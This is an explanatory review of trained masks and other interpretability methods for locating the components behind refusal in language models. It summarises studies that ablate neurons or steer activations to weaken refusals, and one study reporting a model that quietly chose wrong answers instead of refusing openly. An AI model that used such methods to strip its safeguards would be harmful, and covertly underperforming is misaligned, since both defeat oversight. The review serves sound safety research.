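# Trained masks for locating the components behind refusal and other model behaviours, and their reuse on new models

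## What a trained mask is and what it is meant to find

A trained mask is a set of switches laid over a neural network, one for each part, which gradient descent adjusts until the parts still active account for one chosen behaviour. Gradient descent is also used to train the network itself. It calculates how the error would change with each adjustable number, then moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the error. When a mask is trained, the network's own numbers stay fixed and only the switches change. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, use these masks to find which parts of a language model do a particular job, such as completing a sentence with the right name, adding two numbers or refusing a harmful request.

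### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that makes the parts easy to separate. Each token position has a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's list of numbers. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The stream itself does no computing, and whatever a layer adds stays there for all later layers to read unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into logits, one score for each possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

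The parts that add to a token's stream are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP blocks work on each position separately, and each consists of thousands of small units called neurons. The heads in a layer run side by side, and each adds its own output to the sum, so a researcher can remove one head's contribution without changing the other terms. This is why it makes sense to give each part its own switch.

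A component is any part of a model that a researcher can switch off on its own: an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, a single weight, or a connection, which carries one component's output to one particular later component. Dividing a model into smaller parts gives more components. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) counted 1,592,881 connections in Llama-2-7B-chat, which has about seven billion weights.

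### Circuits and how to test them

A circuit is a set of components, or of connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. They test the claim by ablating components, which means switching them off by replacing their output. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. Counterfactual ablation uses the component's output on a counterfactual input, which is a prompt matched to the original but changed so that the behaviour should differ.

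The choice of replacement value matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for a component, and that ablation tends to push a model further from its normal states than counterfactual values do, since a counterfactual value is one the component takes on some input. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of analysis, gives the same warning about zeros.

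Activation patching copies an activation (a component's output on a given input) from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of, say, one MLP block. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces that block's output with the saved one, and records how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every block shows where the model handles the landmark, but not where it handles everything else about the sentence. If the other prompt (the counterfactual input) were an Italian translation, the same procedure would find the parts that track the language. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate behaviours inside language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues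 (2025) say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. For refusal, the natural counterfactual to a harmful request is a harmless one on the same topic and in the same style.

Patching can test whether components are sufficient or necessary for a behaviour, depending on the direction of copying. Copying their original activations into the counterfactual run tests whether they are sufficient, meaning the behaviour appears when only they carry the original information. Copying their counterfactual activations into the original run tests whether they are necessary, meaning the behaviour disappears without that information. Suppose a model refuses only when one head detects a dangerous subject and another detects a request for instructions. Switching off either head stops the refusal, so both are necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. If either head could instead trigger a refusal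 by itself, each would be sufficient and neither would be necessary. A researcher who switched heads off one at a time would then wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Real models contain spare components like this. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which contribute little until another head fails and then take over its function. They cite one measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

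### Faithfulness

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit left on, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. The letter m stands for some measure of the behaviour, in their case a logit difference: how far the logit of one answer exceeds that of its rival.

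Suppose m is the logit of "I" (as in "I cannot help") minus the logit of "Sure" on a harmful prompt. Say m is 5 in the full model and −3 in the fully ablated model, where every component takes its value from a harmless prompt. If the circuit alone gives m = 3, then f = (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the difference. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model.

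The score can also go above 1. Some components work against the behaviour, and a circuit that leaves them out may give m = 7, so that f = 1.25. This may be a better circuit for finding the components that promote refusal, but for describing what the model actually does, 1.25 should count as just as far off as 0.75. Mueller and colleagues found that papers mixed these two aims, so they report a separate measure for each. Both measures use faithfulness at many circuit sizes. The first is the area under the resulting curve, and the second is the area between the curve and 1. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka attribution* that, with the area under the curve, very high values at some sizes can make up for poor ones at others.

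A faithfulness score means little without the share kept, the percentage of components that the mask leaves on, because a mask that keeps everything scores exactly 1 without locating anything. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80 per cent of the performance with 1 per cent of the components more impressive than recovering 90 per cent with 10 per cent. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) stress in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the type of ablation matters too, and that changing it can reverse the ranking of methods. The score also tests only sufficiency. In the example of the two heads that can each set off a refusal, a circuit containing just one of them could score 1, even though the model would still refuse without that head.

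### Refusal and how researchers score it

A chat model refuses when it declines to carry out a request, usually one it treats as harmful. Developers train it to do this after it has learned to predict text. A model that has only been trained to predict text is called a base model. Refusals are harder to mark than the one-token answers in a name-completion task, because a refusal can run to several sentences and researchers need a rule for recognising one.

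The simplest way to detect a refusal is to look for stock phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses a list of twelve, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of them. This takes almost no compute and is easy to reproduce, but it works well only if the model words its refusals in similar ways. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a comparison with three human annotators in which phrase matching came close to their judgments on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for needless refusals. Phrase matching did much worse on a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), Yang, Meier and colleagues labelled such a model's answers to 50 harmful instructions by hand. Phrase matching never mistook a compliant answer for a refusal, but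 it caught only 36 per cent of the refusals. It is also less reliable on base models, which have not learned the stock phrases.

A phrase match also gives only a yes or no, so gradient descent can't use it. Researchers can instead use the logit of a refusing first word minus that of a complying one, as in the example above. This gap changes smoothly as components are turned on and off, and measuring it doesn't require the model to write an answer. But it can mislead, because it shrinks both when the complying word's logit rises and when the model is breaking down and all its logits move closer together. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual answers for this reason. The first word may also be a poor predictor of the rest of the answer. Mehrbod and colleagues, who trained mainly on the first token, found that their ablated model avoided opening with "Sure" but produced nonsense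 when it had to write the whole answer.

The remaining option is to have a classifier, usually another language model, read the full answer. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) do this in *SORRY-Bench*, a set of 440 unsafe instructions for testing refusal. They count an answer as compliance if it contains substantial content that helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology, and as refusal otherwise, even if it opens with "Sure". They collected more than 7,000 human judgments and found that small models fine-tuned on them agreed with people over 80 per cent of the time. In ablation experiments, this criterion can make a badly damaged model look very cautious, because nonsense doesn't help with the request and so counts as refusal.

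Other classifiers measure something slightly different from refusal. Llama Guard, a family of safety models from Meta, labels answers safe or unsafe, and a safe answer need not be a refusal. A Llama Guard model still did well in Yang and colleagues' comparison, correctly classifying 84 per cent of refusals and 88 per cent of compliant answers. But *Beyond Shallow Alignment* found that Llama Guard 3 usually reported fewer needless refusals in fine-tuned models than phrase matching did. Some papers use two classifiers. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) count an answer as a refusal if either classifier flags it, which should miss fewer refusals but raise more false alarms.

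Many studies instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts that produce the unwanted output. Errors in judging the outputs affect this rate.

### Hand analysis, attribution scores and trained masks

Researchers have three main ways of deciding which components belong in a circuit. In hand analysis, a researcher patches components, forms a hypothesis about what each one does, and tests it with further patches. This explains what the components do as well as identifying them, but it is slow, and exact patching takes a separate run of the model for each component. Because components interact, a complete account would require testing every combination. That takes 2ⁿ runs for n components, as Arora and colleagues note, or more than a million for twenty heads. Automated searches such as ACDC handle the routine part by removing connections one at a time and keeping those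 whose removal changes the output too much, but they still need many runs.

Attribution scores estimate the effect of patching each component without doing the patching. The researcher takes the difference between a component's activations on the original and counterfactual inputs and multiplies it by the gradient, which indicates how strongly the output responds to a small change in that activation. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components. The researcher then ranks the components and keeps those above some threshold. This method takes very little compute, but it assumes that the output changes linearly with each activation, and it scores each component as if the others stayed on.

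A trained mask gives each component a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (on). At a gate of 0.3, a component passes on 30 per cent of its own output mixed with 70 per cent of the replacement value. Training adjusts all the gates together to turn off as many components as possible while preserving the behaviour, and the researcher then rounds each gate to on or off. Because the gates are adjusted together, training can detect combinations that are missed when components are scored separately. For example, if either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, ablating each in turn suggests that neither is needed. Mask training has to keep one of them on, because turning both off loses the behaviour.

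Papers use overlapping terms for these methods. Mehrbod and colleagues use "mask" both for the connections with the highest attribution scores and for the result of training. Kasliwal and colleagues use "attribution mask" for the top-scoring fraction of components, which they select without training any gates. *SafeSeek* (2026) has "attribution" in its title but learns its masks by gradient descent. "Attribution mask" is not a standard term, and better search terms for trained masks are "differentiable masking", "subnetwork probing", "edge pruning" (where the gates sit on connections) and "circuit mask". Searching for "pruning" alone mostly returns work on making models smaller and faster, which aims to keep all of a model's abilities rather than isolate one.

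Some methods combine features of trained masks and attribution scores. Arora and colleagues train gates but vary the number left on from step to step, which produces a ranking of all components, much like a set of attribution scores. They also prove that the first gradient in their training is a version of a standard attribution score, so the two approaches differ partly in how long training continues.

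The first question about trained masks is whether their benefits justify the extra training. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between fast scores that are unfaithful to the model and faithful masks that take a lot of computation. Hand analysis takes human time as well as computation. The computation needed to train a mask would matter less if the mask could be reused. Developers update their models often, and a mask fitted to one version might still fit the next, but a different model has other layers and heads, so there is no obvious place to put the old gates. A mask also shows where a behaviour is located without explaining what the components there compute. Because training selected the gates for their score, a high score may reflect what gradient descent could assemble from the network's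 parts more than how the model normally works.

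## Locating refusal by hand and by gradient scores

Several groups have looked for the components behind refusal without training a mask. The earliest of these groups patched components by hand in one small chat model. Later groups scored thousands or millions of components automatically and kept the ones that ranked highest.

### Patching refusal into a harmless request

The 2023 blog post *Refusal mechanisms* studied Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat. It used 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions written from a single template, "Tell me how to make a ...", so that only the object changed, such as a bomb or a pie. Its refusal score was the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the end of the prompt, which separated the two sets cleanly.

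The team then copied activations from harmful runs into harmless ones. Unsurprisingly, copying early activations at the object's position changed the subject from a pie to a bomb, and copying late activations at the last position transferred the finished answer. They also found a refusal signal partway through the model, at a position that held only chat formatting. When they patched the residual stream there, the model refused to explain how to make a pie and warned about food safety. The model still identified the subject correctly, so the researchers suggested that it represents a task separately from whether the task is harmful.

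To find the source of the signal, they patched attention heads one at a time and kept the six that scored above a hand-set threshold of 0.005. Patching all six together produced a hedged answer, in which the model declined to give a pie recipe with illegal ingredients but offered to help with an ordinary one. The six heads were enough to make the model open with a plain refusal, but only when their contribution was doubled.

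The six heads were not necessary for refusal. Answering a reader's question under the post, the researchers said they had also replaced the heads' outputs on harmful prompts with those from harmless prompts, and had ablated the heads in a separate test. The model still refused strongly both times, so it must have other ways of producing refusals, which patching into harmless prompts had not revealed.

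In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Tan looked for a fuller circuit in a smaller chat model from Google. The paper is an informal write-up submitted as an application to a research mentoring programme, and most of it rests on three pairs of prompts that differ in one word. Patching single attention or MLP blocks had very little effect. Tan attributes this to many blocks each contributing a small amount to refusal, and to self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one.

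Tan tested for self-repair by removing the internal refusal signal at different depths and measuring how much of it later layers restored. More of the signal came back when it was removed earlier, and after one early removal it returned almost to its original strength. Some of this may not be repair, because Tan also found that the middle layers normally write much of the signal, and they can still do so when the removal happens before them.

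Patching blocks in groups gave clearer results. Early MLP blocks process the harmful word, middle layers carry the information to the end of the prompt, and late MLP blocks turn it into a reply. Of the 48 heads in the middle layers, Tan picked out eight that attended strongly from the last token to the harmful word. Replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs from harmless prompts moved the refusal score 90 per cent of the way to its value on those prompts, and the model stopped refusing the three harmful requests.

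Tan then tried the same replacement on a larger and more varied set of prompts. The logit score moved again, but the model refused as often as before, which Tan discovered only by checking the written answers. The eight heads apparently mattered only in the format of the original prompts, where the harmful word comes at the end. Tan calls the project "a largely negative result" and doubts that a crisp refusal circuit exists.

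### Explaining a withheld answer

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each. It answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about what guessing would give. The model was picking wrong answers where it might have refused openly.

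The researchers worked with features, which are patterns of activation that a separately trained network picks out and that people label by looking at the texts that set them off. They tested three explanations:

- The model might have come to treat the wrong answer as true. It had not: in 93 per cent of cases, the feature for a correct answer was still more active on the correct option.
- The attention heads that normally bring the chosen answer forward might still choose correctly, with a later layer reversing the choice. This was wrong too, because those heads often attended to the incorrect option.
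- Features related to refusal might interfere with those heads. The evidence supported this one.

The interference came mainly from a feature that is active when the model detects harm and offers the user an alternative. Together with features that detect harmful phrases, it lowered the heads' attention until the two options scored about the same, which fits the near-chance accuracy. Suppressing the first feature alone brought accuracy back to 93 per cent.

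Suppressing harm detection on the correct answer did not consistently restore accuracy, although it should also have done so if harm detection there drives attention away from that answer. Raising harm detection on the incorrect answer did raise accuracy, to 81 per cent. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection may be spread across many layers, and they note that their features leave part of the activations unexplained. They ask readers to treat the work like early results shared at a lab meeting.

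Unlike a list of important components, the analysis describes which signal disrupts which step, even in this preliminary form. But it depended on earlier work showing how such models answer ordinary multiple-choice questions, and researchers rarely know that much about a behaviour before they start. People also had to think of each of the three hypotheses.

### Scoring every component

An automatic search scores each component instead of relying on hypotheses. The simplest kind of score needs no gradients. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) describe one, contrastive neuron attribution, in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*. They run a model on harmful and benign prompts, average each MLP neuron's activation over each set, and rank the neurons by the difference. They discard neurons that are highly active on almost any text and keep the top 0.1 per cent, a share they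 chose because it reliably changed the models' behaviour.

Herring and colleagues tested eight chat models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Ablating the selected neurons cut refusals by more than half in six of them, without causing the repetitive text that marks a damaged model. This shows that at least some of the neurons affect refusal, which the score alone could not show because a neuron can respond to harmful prompts without influencing the answer. They say that the standard faithfulness measures don't apply directly to their method, so nobody knows how much of the refusal behaviour these neurons would reproduce alone.

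They report two baseline refusal rates for the same unmodified models on 100 harmful prompts. For the smallest Llama model, the rates are 43 and 90 per cent. They attribute the gap to using a smaller set of prompts to find neurons, but the size of that set cannot change how often an unmodified model refuses.

Herring and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. In both, the neurons that best separated harmful from benign prompts lay mostly in the last layers, but ablating them in base models changed the content of the text and had little effect on refusal. They conclude that fine-tuning turns an existing structure into a refusal mechanism. The evidence for this is weak. In the two model pairs they examined closely, only 8.5 and 14 per cent of the top 200 neurons were the same before and after fine-tuning. Neurons selected for naming capital cities or for making verbs agree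 with their subjects also clustered in the late layers. Base models also rarely refuse, so an ablation has little refusal to remove.

Basic attribution scores can fail badly when a component's effect on the output levels off. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual input, and the output rises one for one with the activation up to an activation of 1, then stays flat. Patching the neuron would change the output by 1. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so the attribution score is 4 × 0 = 0.

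Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs. At activations of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their average is 0.25. Multiplying that by the difference in activation, 4, gives the correct effect of 1.

Kasliwal and colleagues use integrated gradients in C-ΔΘ, a method for making a model refuse a chosen category of request more often. It has five steps:

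1. They take a harmful request and add the opening of a refusal. For the counterfactual input, they add the opening of a compliant answer to the same request. They have more than 100 openings of each kind.
2. They score each output channel of the MLP blocks (one of the numbers that a block adds to the residual stream) by how much replacing it would shift the model's prediction of the next token.
3. They average the size of the scores over many requests and keep the top 15 or 20 per cent of channels, which hold less than 5 per cent of the model's parameters.
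4. They fine-tune two copies of the model, one on refusals and one on compliant answers, and let only the weights of the selected channels change.
5. They subtract the second copy's weights from the first's and add a multiple of the difference to the original model.

The counterfactual input contains the same harmful request as the original and differs only in how the answer begins, so the scores may be higher for channels that continue a refusal than for channels that determine whether the model refuses.

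Two controls test whether the selection matters. In the first, Kasliwal and colleagues edited the same type of weights without restricting the edit to the selected channels. On requests about crime, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then refused 86.0 per cent of harmful prompts but also 15.4 per cent of harmless ones. With the selection, it refused 83.6 per cent of harmful prompts and only 2.6 per cent of harmless ones, so selecting the channels made the edit more precise.

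The second control repeated the edit on the lowest-scoring channels. On Llama, this raised refusals by about 20 percentage points less on average than editing the highest-scoring channels. On Gemma-3-4B-IT, however, it raised refusal of crime requests from 34.8 to 79.8 per cent, close to the 90.8 per cent reached by editing the highest-scoring channels. Fine-tuning can evidently build refusal into channels that had little to do with it before, so a successful edit is weak evidence that refusal was located in the edited channels in the original model.

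Kasliwal and colleagues also compared the channels selected for five categories of harm in Llama. Across pairs of categories, an average of 57 per cent of the channels selected for at least one of the two were selected for both. Random selections of the same size would give about 11 per cent. They conclude that the categories largely share one mechanism. However, they used the same refusal and compliance openings for every category, which alone would produce some of the overlap.

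### Checking whether the scores choose well

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compares seven ways of ranking components, which are rows of weight matrices that each produce one output number. Four of the rankings are simple: random order, weight size, average activation, and weights combined with activations. The other three are integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output's score backwards and divides it among the components of each layer), and a combination of the two.

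The first test measured ordinary text prediction in five base models. If a ranking is good, zeroing the lowest-ranked rows should do little damage, and zeroing the highest-ranked rows should do a lot. The measure of damage was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the 30 per cent of rows that ranked lowest by average activation raised perplexity to about 140,000. Perplexity was 98 when the rows were ranked by integrated gradients and 66 when the combined ranking was used.

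A ranking can be stable and still be poor, because a method can make the same mistake every time. The ranking by average activation barely changed when the researchers used 8 text samples instead of 128 (a rank correlation of 0.994). Relevance propagation was less stable, at 0.913, but chose far better.

In their second test, they checked whether the rankings could find rows relevant to refusal in four chat models. For each row, they estimated how strongly it pushed the model towards a compliant opening on harmful requests, then subtracted the same estimate for matched harmless requests. They also lowered the scores of rows that the model needs for ordinary text. Zeroing the top-ranked rows should make the model refuse more, so the search finds rows that suppress refusal, which may not be the rows that produce it.

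In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing rows chosen by gradient-based rankings raised refusal of hateful and criminal requests to between 82 and 95 per cent, while the model refused at most 8 per cent of matched harmless requests. Each figure is the best of 36 settings that met limits on side effects. To check that the particular rows mattered, Eswar and colleagues also zeroed random rows, with the same number in each layer. The model then refused 26 per cent of criminal requests, compared with 93 per cent when they zeroed the selected rows. For medical requests, where they had to zero a tenth of all rows, the model refused almost nothing when the rows were random. This control shows that their classifier was not simply counting a broken model's output as refusal.

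The edits also raised refusals of harmless prompts written to look dangerous from 30 per cent to between 57 and 88 per cent. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points even with the edits for hate and crime, where the method worked best. General ability collapsed with the edits for medical and legal requests. The selected rows clearly affect refusal, but they affect other abilities too.

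The audit also found that integrated gradients and relevance propagation shared only 3 to 6 per cent of their top rows, although both selections made the models refuse. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest models, but on the larger ones each method did better in half of the comparisons. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim only that their rows are sufficient, not that they are necessary. The high overlap that Kasliwal and colleagues found may reflect the method as much as the model, because they applied one scoring method to several kinds of request.

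### Removing components one at a time

Earlier research had found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal in many chat models, and that researchers can steer a model (change its behaviour by altering its activations as it runs) along that direction. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards et al., ICML 2026) examines which components build up the direction. These components are whole attention and MLP blocks, a few dozen per model, located before the point where the steering takes place.

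They began by steering all of these blocks, then dropped them one by one in two stages. In the first stage, they used a quick internal measurement to drop the block that contributed least each time, and stopped when the effect would have fallen below 95 per cent of its original size. In the second stage, they scored the model's full answers instead, and stopped when dropping any further block would have lowered the attack success rate by more than 5 percentage points. Across four models, steering only the remaining blocks, which were 28 to 48 per cent of the total, preserved 88 to 101 per cent of the steering effect.

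Steering only the dropped blocks had almost no effect in two of the models (1.6 and 3.3 per cent) but a larger effect in the other two (17.8 and 34.6 per cent). Those two models evidently carry some of the refusal signal outside the selected set.

At the start of the second stage, leaving out any single block made almost no difference in any of the four models. Individual blocks became important only after others had been removed, which is further evidence of redundancy. When the researchers varied the thresholds and broke ties at random, a core of 8 to 12 components stayed in the set, so the result does not depend heavily on the exact order of removal.

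They found a set of places where steering works, which is different from a circuit that could refuse by itself. The 88 to 101 per cent range is a comparison between interventions, not a faithfulness score. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of a model's connections were enough to recover the effect of refusal steering over several tokens, and that steering directions obtained in different ways acted through similar circuits. The neuron audit, by contrast, found nearly separate sets of rows. The difference may be that steering directions for the same behaviour all enter the model at a similar place.

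### Components that stay silent

Some backups do not show up in a normal run. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found many of them with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large collection. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons. For example, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* used gradients to trace the refusal direction back to earlier layers, and for a prompt about hugging, the most influential feature was one for sexual content.

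Prakash and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-IT with 861 harmful prompts. For each prompt, they gathered features close to the refusal direction and tried to prune them to a smaller set whose ablation stopped the refusal. They succeeded for about a third of the prompts in Gemma and 70 per cent in Llama. Across all prompts, the sets contained 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Ablating the same number of random active features almost never stopped the refusal.

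Prakash and colleagues then found that 1,656 of the selected features in Gemma and 77 in Llama were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. When these features were left out of the ablation, it stopped working on many prompts, even though ablating a feature that is already zero does nothing. The researchers concluded that the inactive features switch on when others are turned off, and confirmed this by ablating the active features and recording the activations of the inactive ones.

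Backup components are a serious problem for any score based on a normal run. If a backup is inactive on both the original and the counterfactual input, its attribution score is zero, however important it becomes when other components are switched off. Contrastive neuron attribution misses such backups too. A search has to switch some components off to find the ones that replace them.

The features were less readable than the researchers had hoped. Most of their automatic descriptions were about programming or punctuation, and only some were about harm or violence. When three people assigned a sample of features to categories of harm, their labels matched the activation-based labels only 13 per cent of the time. Prakash and colleagues also cite evidence that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30 per cent of their features.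 A second run of the search might therefore return a rather different list.

### Choices left to the researcher

In all of this work, the researchers repeat the search for each model. Siu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of their four models, and Eswar and colleagues advise testing the scoring method on each new architecture because the best one changes. The components found also depend on the prompts. Tan's eight heads were no longer important when the harmful word moved, and nobody could have predicted this from the original three pairs.

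Researchers also choose where to end the list of components. The Llama-2 team used a patching score of 0.005 as the cut-off, Herring and colleagues kept 0.1 per cent of neurons, and Kasliwal and colleagues kept 15 or 20 per cent of channels. These cut-offs gave useful results, but none marks a natural boundary between components that take part in refusal and those that don't. The reported size of a refusal circuit therefore depends partly on the cut-off, and comparing sizes between papers means little when one counts neurons and another counts whole blocks.

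Siu and colleagues considered training a mask to select components, but decided against it because gradient descent can't use the attack success rate. They could have trained on a substitute, such as the probability of words that open a refusal, but saw no guarantee that this would select the components that change the full answer.

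## How a mask over activations is trained

Siu and colleagues pointed out that gradient descent can't use an attack success rate, so mask training uses a smooth measure of the behaviour instead. Gradient descent works by making many small adjustments, so it also can't train switches that are only on or off. The mask therefore uses gates that can take any value between 0 and 1 until training ends.

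*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced Edge Pruning, a method that includes all the steps of training a mask. An edge is a connection between components. The team tested the method on tasks such as completing a sentence with the right name, not on refusal, but the same steps apply to any behaviour that shows up in a model's next-token probabilities.

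### Choosing the components

The researcher first decides what to put gates on. GPT-2 small, an early language model that many of these studies use, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Gating whole heads and blocks would need only 156 gates.

There are far more connections than components, because a component's output can reach every later component. A head also reads the residual stream in three ways: as a query (what to look for), a key (what other positions can match) and a value (what to pass on). An earlier component can connect separately to each of these. On this basis, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3,872,820 in CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters.

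Bhaskar and colleagues put gates on a head's connections rather than on the head itself, because this shows which later components use the head's output as well as whether the head matters.

### What a closed gate passes on

Each gate z mixes two activations:

gated activation = z · (activation on the original input) + (1 − z) · (activation on the counterfactual input)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a harmful prompt and 1 on the matching harmless prompt. At z = 0.8, the gate passes on 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. Because this value changes smoothly with z, the training procedure can measure how a small change in z affects the model's output.

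De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) used an early version of this formula in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* They trained the replacement value along with the gates, whereas Edge Pruning uses the counterfactual activation.

One drawback of counterfactual values is that the two prompts must match token for token, because activations are replaced position by position. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The word "not" shifts everything after it, so a closed gate at "city" would pass on the activation for "a". Pairs of harmful and harmless requests need the same matching.

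With counterfactual ablation, closed gates also let through whatever the two prompts have in common. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a small model must keep track of whether a variable in a Python program holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the name gets through even when the gates on the components that copy it are closed, and the circuit leaves those components out. The paper therefore uses mean ablation, which gave more complete circuits but made good scores harder to reach. By the same reasoning, a refusal mask trained with counterfactual ablation on "how to make a bomb" and "how to make a pie" could leave out the components that detect a request for instructions.

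Li and Janson distinguish two ways ablation can harm a model's output. It deletes the information a component carried, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. If a model uses a single component to tell two inputs apart, deleting that component's information should leave the model giving each answer a probability of 0.5, but inserting the component's value from the other input makes the model give the wrong answer with complete confidence. Counterfactual ablation can have this effect in a refusal study, because a closed gate passes on a signal that the request is harmless.

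Their alternative, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the component fixed at a, full model)

Here L measures how far the two models' predictions differ. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's average output. For the median component of GPT-2 small on a name-completion task, ablating with this constant caused 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation.

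Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage, so a low score under it is not evidence that the mask keeps the right parts of the model. Li and Janson checked that the constants alone could not produce the behaviour. With randomly chosen connections left on, the loss was 2.72, compared with 0.18 for the trained circuit. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues got better results from circuits found with counterfactual ablation, which they had expected because the benchmark also tests circuits that way.

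### Running the gated model

Normally, every component adds its output to the residual stream, a single running sum that all later components read. When each connection has its own gate, one later component may receive a head's original output while another receives the counterfactual one, so the two can't read the same sum.

Bhaskar and colleagues solve this by keeping the earlier outputs in a list and adding them up separately for each reader:

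input to component i = Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ ]

The sum covers every earlier component j, plus the token's initial embedding. zⱼᵢ is the gate on the connection from j to i, and yⱼ and ỹⱼ are j's outputs on the original and counterfactual inputs. When all gates are 1, the formula gives the ordinary residual stream, so the model behaves normally.

In each training step, the model first runs on the counterfactual input to collect every ỹⱼ. It then runs on the original input with the gates in place.

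When only the connections had gates, training had trouble switching off enough of them. Bhaskar and colleagues added a gate for each component and multiplied each connection's gate by that of the component it comes from. For example, a connection gate of 0.9 and a component gate of 0.2 give an effective gate of 0.18. Closing a component's gate switches off all its outgoing connections at once, which quickly removes unimportant parts of the model.

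### Comparing the outputs

Edge Pruning compares the gated model with the full model by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ p_full(y) · log( p_full(y) / p_gated(y) )

The sum runs over every possible next token y. Suppose the full model gives "I" (as in "I cannot help") a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" a probability of 0.1, while the gated model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.5) + 0.1 × log(0.25) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. The divergence is zero only when the two models' probabilities match.

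The mask could instead be trained so that the gated model gives the correct answer. Gao and colleagues do this, pruning until the error on the task reaches a set level. Li and Janson prefer to match the full model's output, so that leaving out components that work against the correct answer does not improve a circuit's score. Matching also makes better use of data, because each example provides the full model's probability for every token instead of a single correct answer.

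Matching the full model's output is also useful for refusal because nobody has to decide which answer is correct. If the full model refuses a prompt half the time, the gated model should too. But if the loss covers only the first token, a circuit can reproduce the opening of a refusal and fail on the rest, as Mehrbod and colleagues found.

### Penalising open gates

If training only matched the full model, it could leave every gate open and score perfectly. The loss therefore includes a charge for open gates. In its simplest form:

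total loss = KL + λ · (number of open gates)

Training adds a penalty of λ to the loss for each component kept on. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the divergence is currently 0.200. Dropping component A would raise the divergence to 0.230, which adds 0.030 to the loss and removes only 0.010 of penalty, so A stays on. Dropping component B would raise the divergence to 0.204, which adds 0.004 and removes 0.010, so B is dropped. Li and Janson state the general rule that a connection should stay in the circuit if ablating it would add more than λ to the loss.

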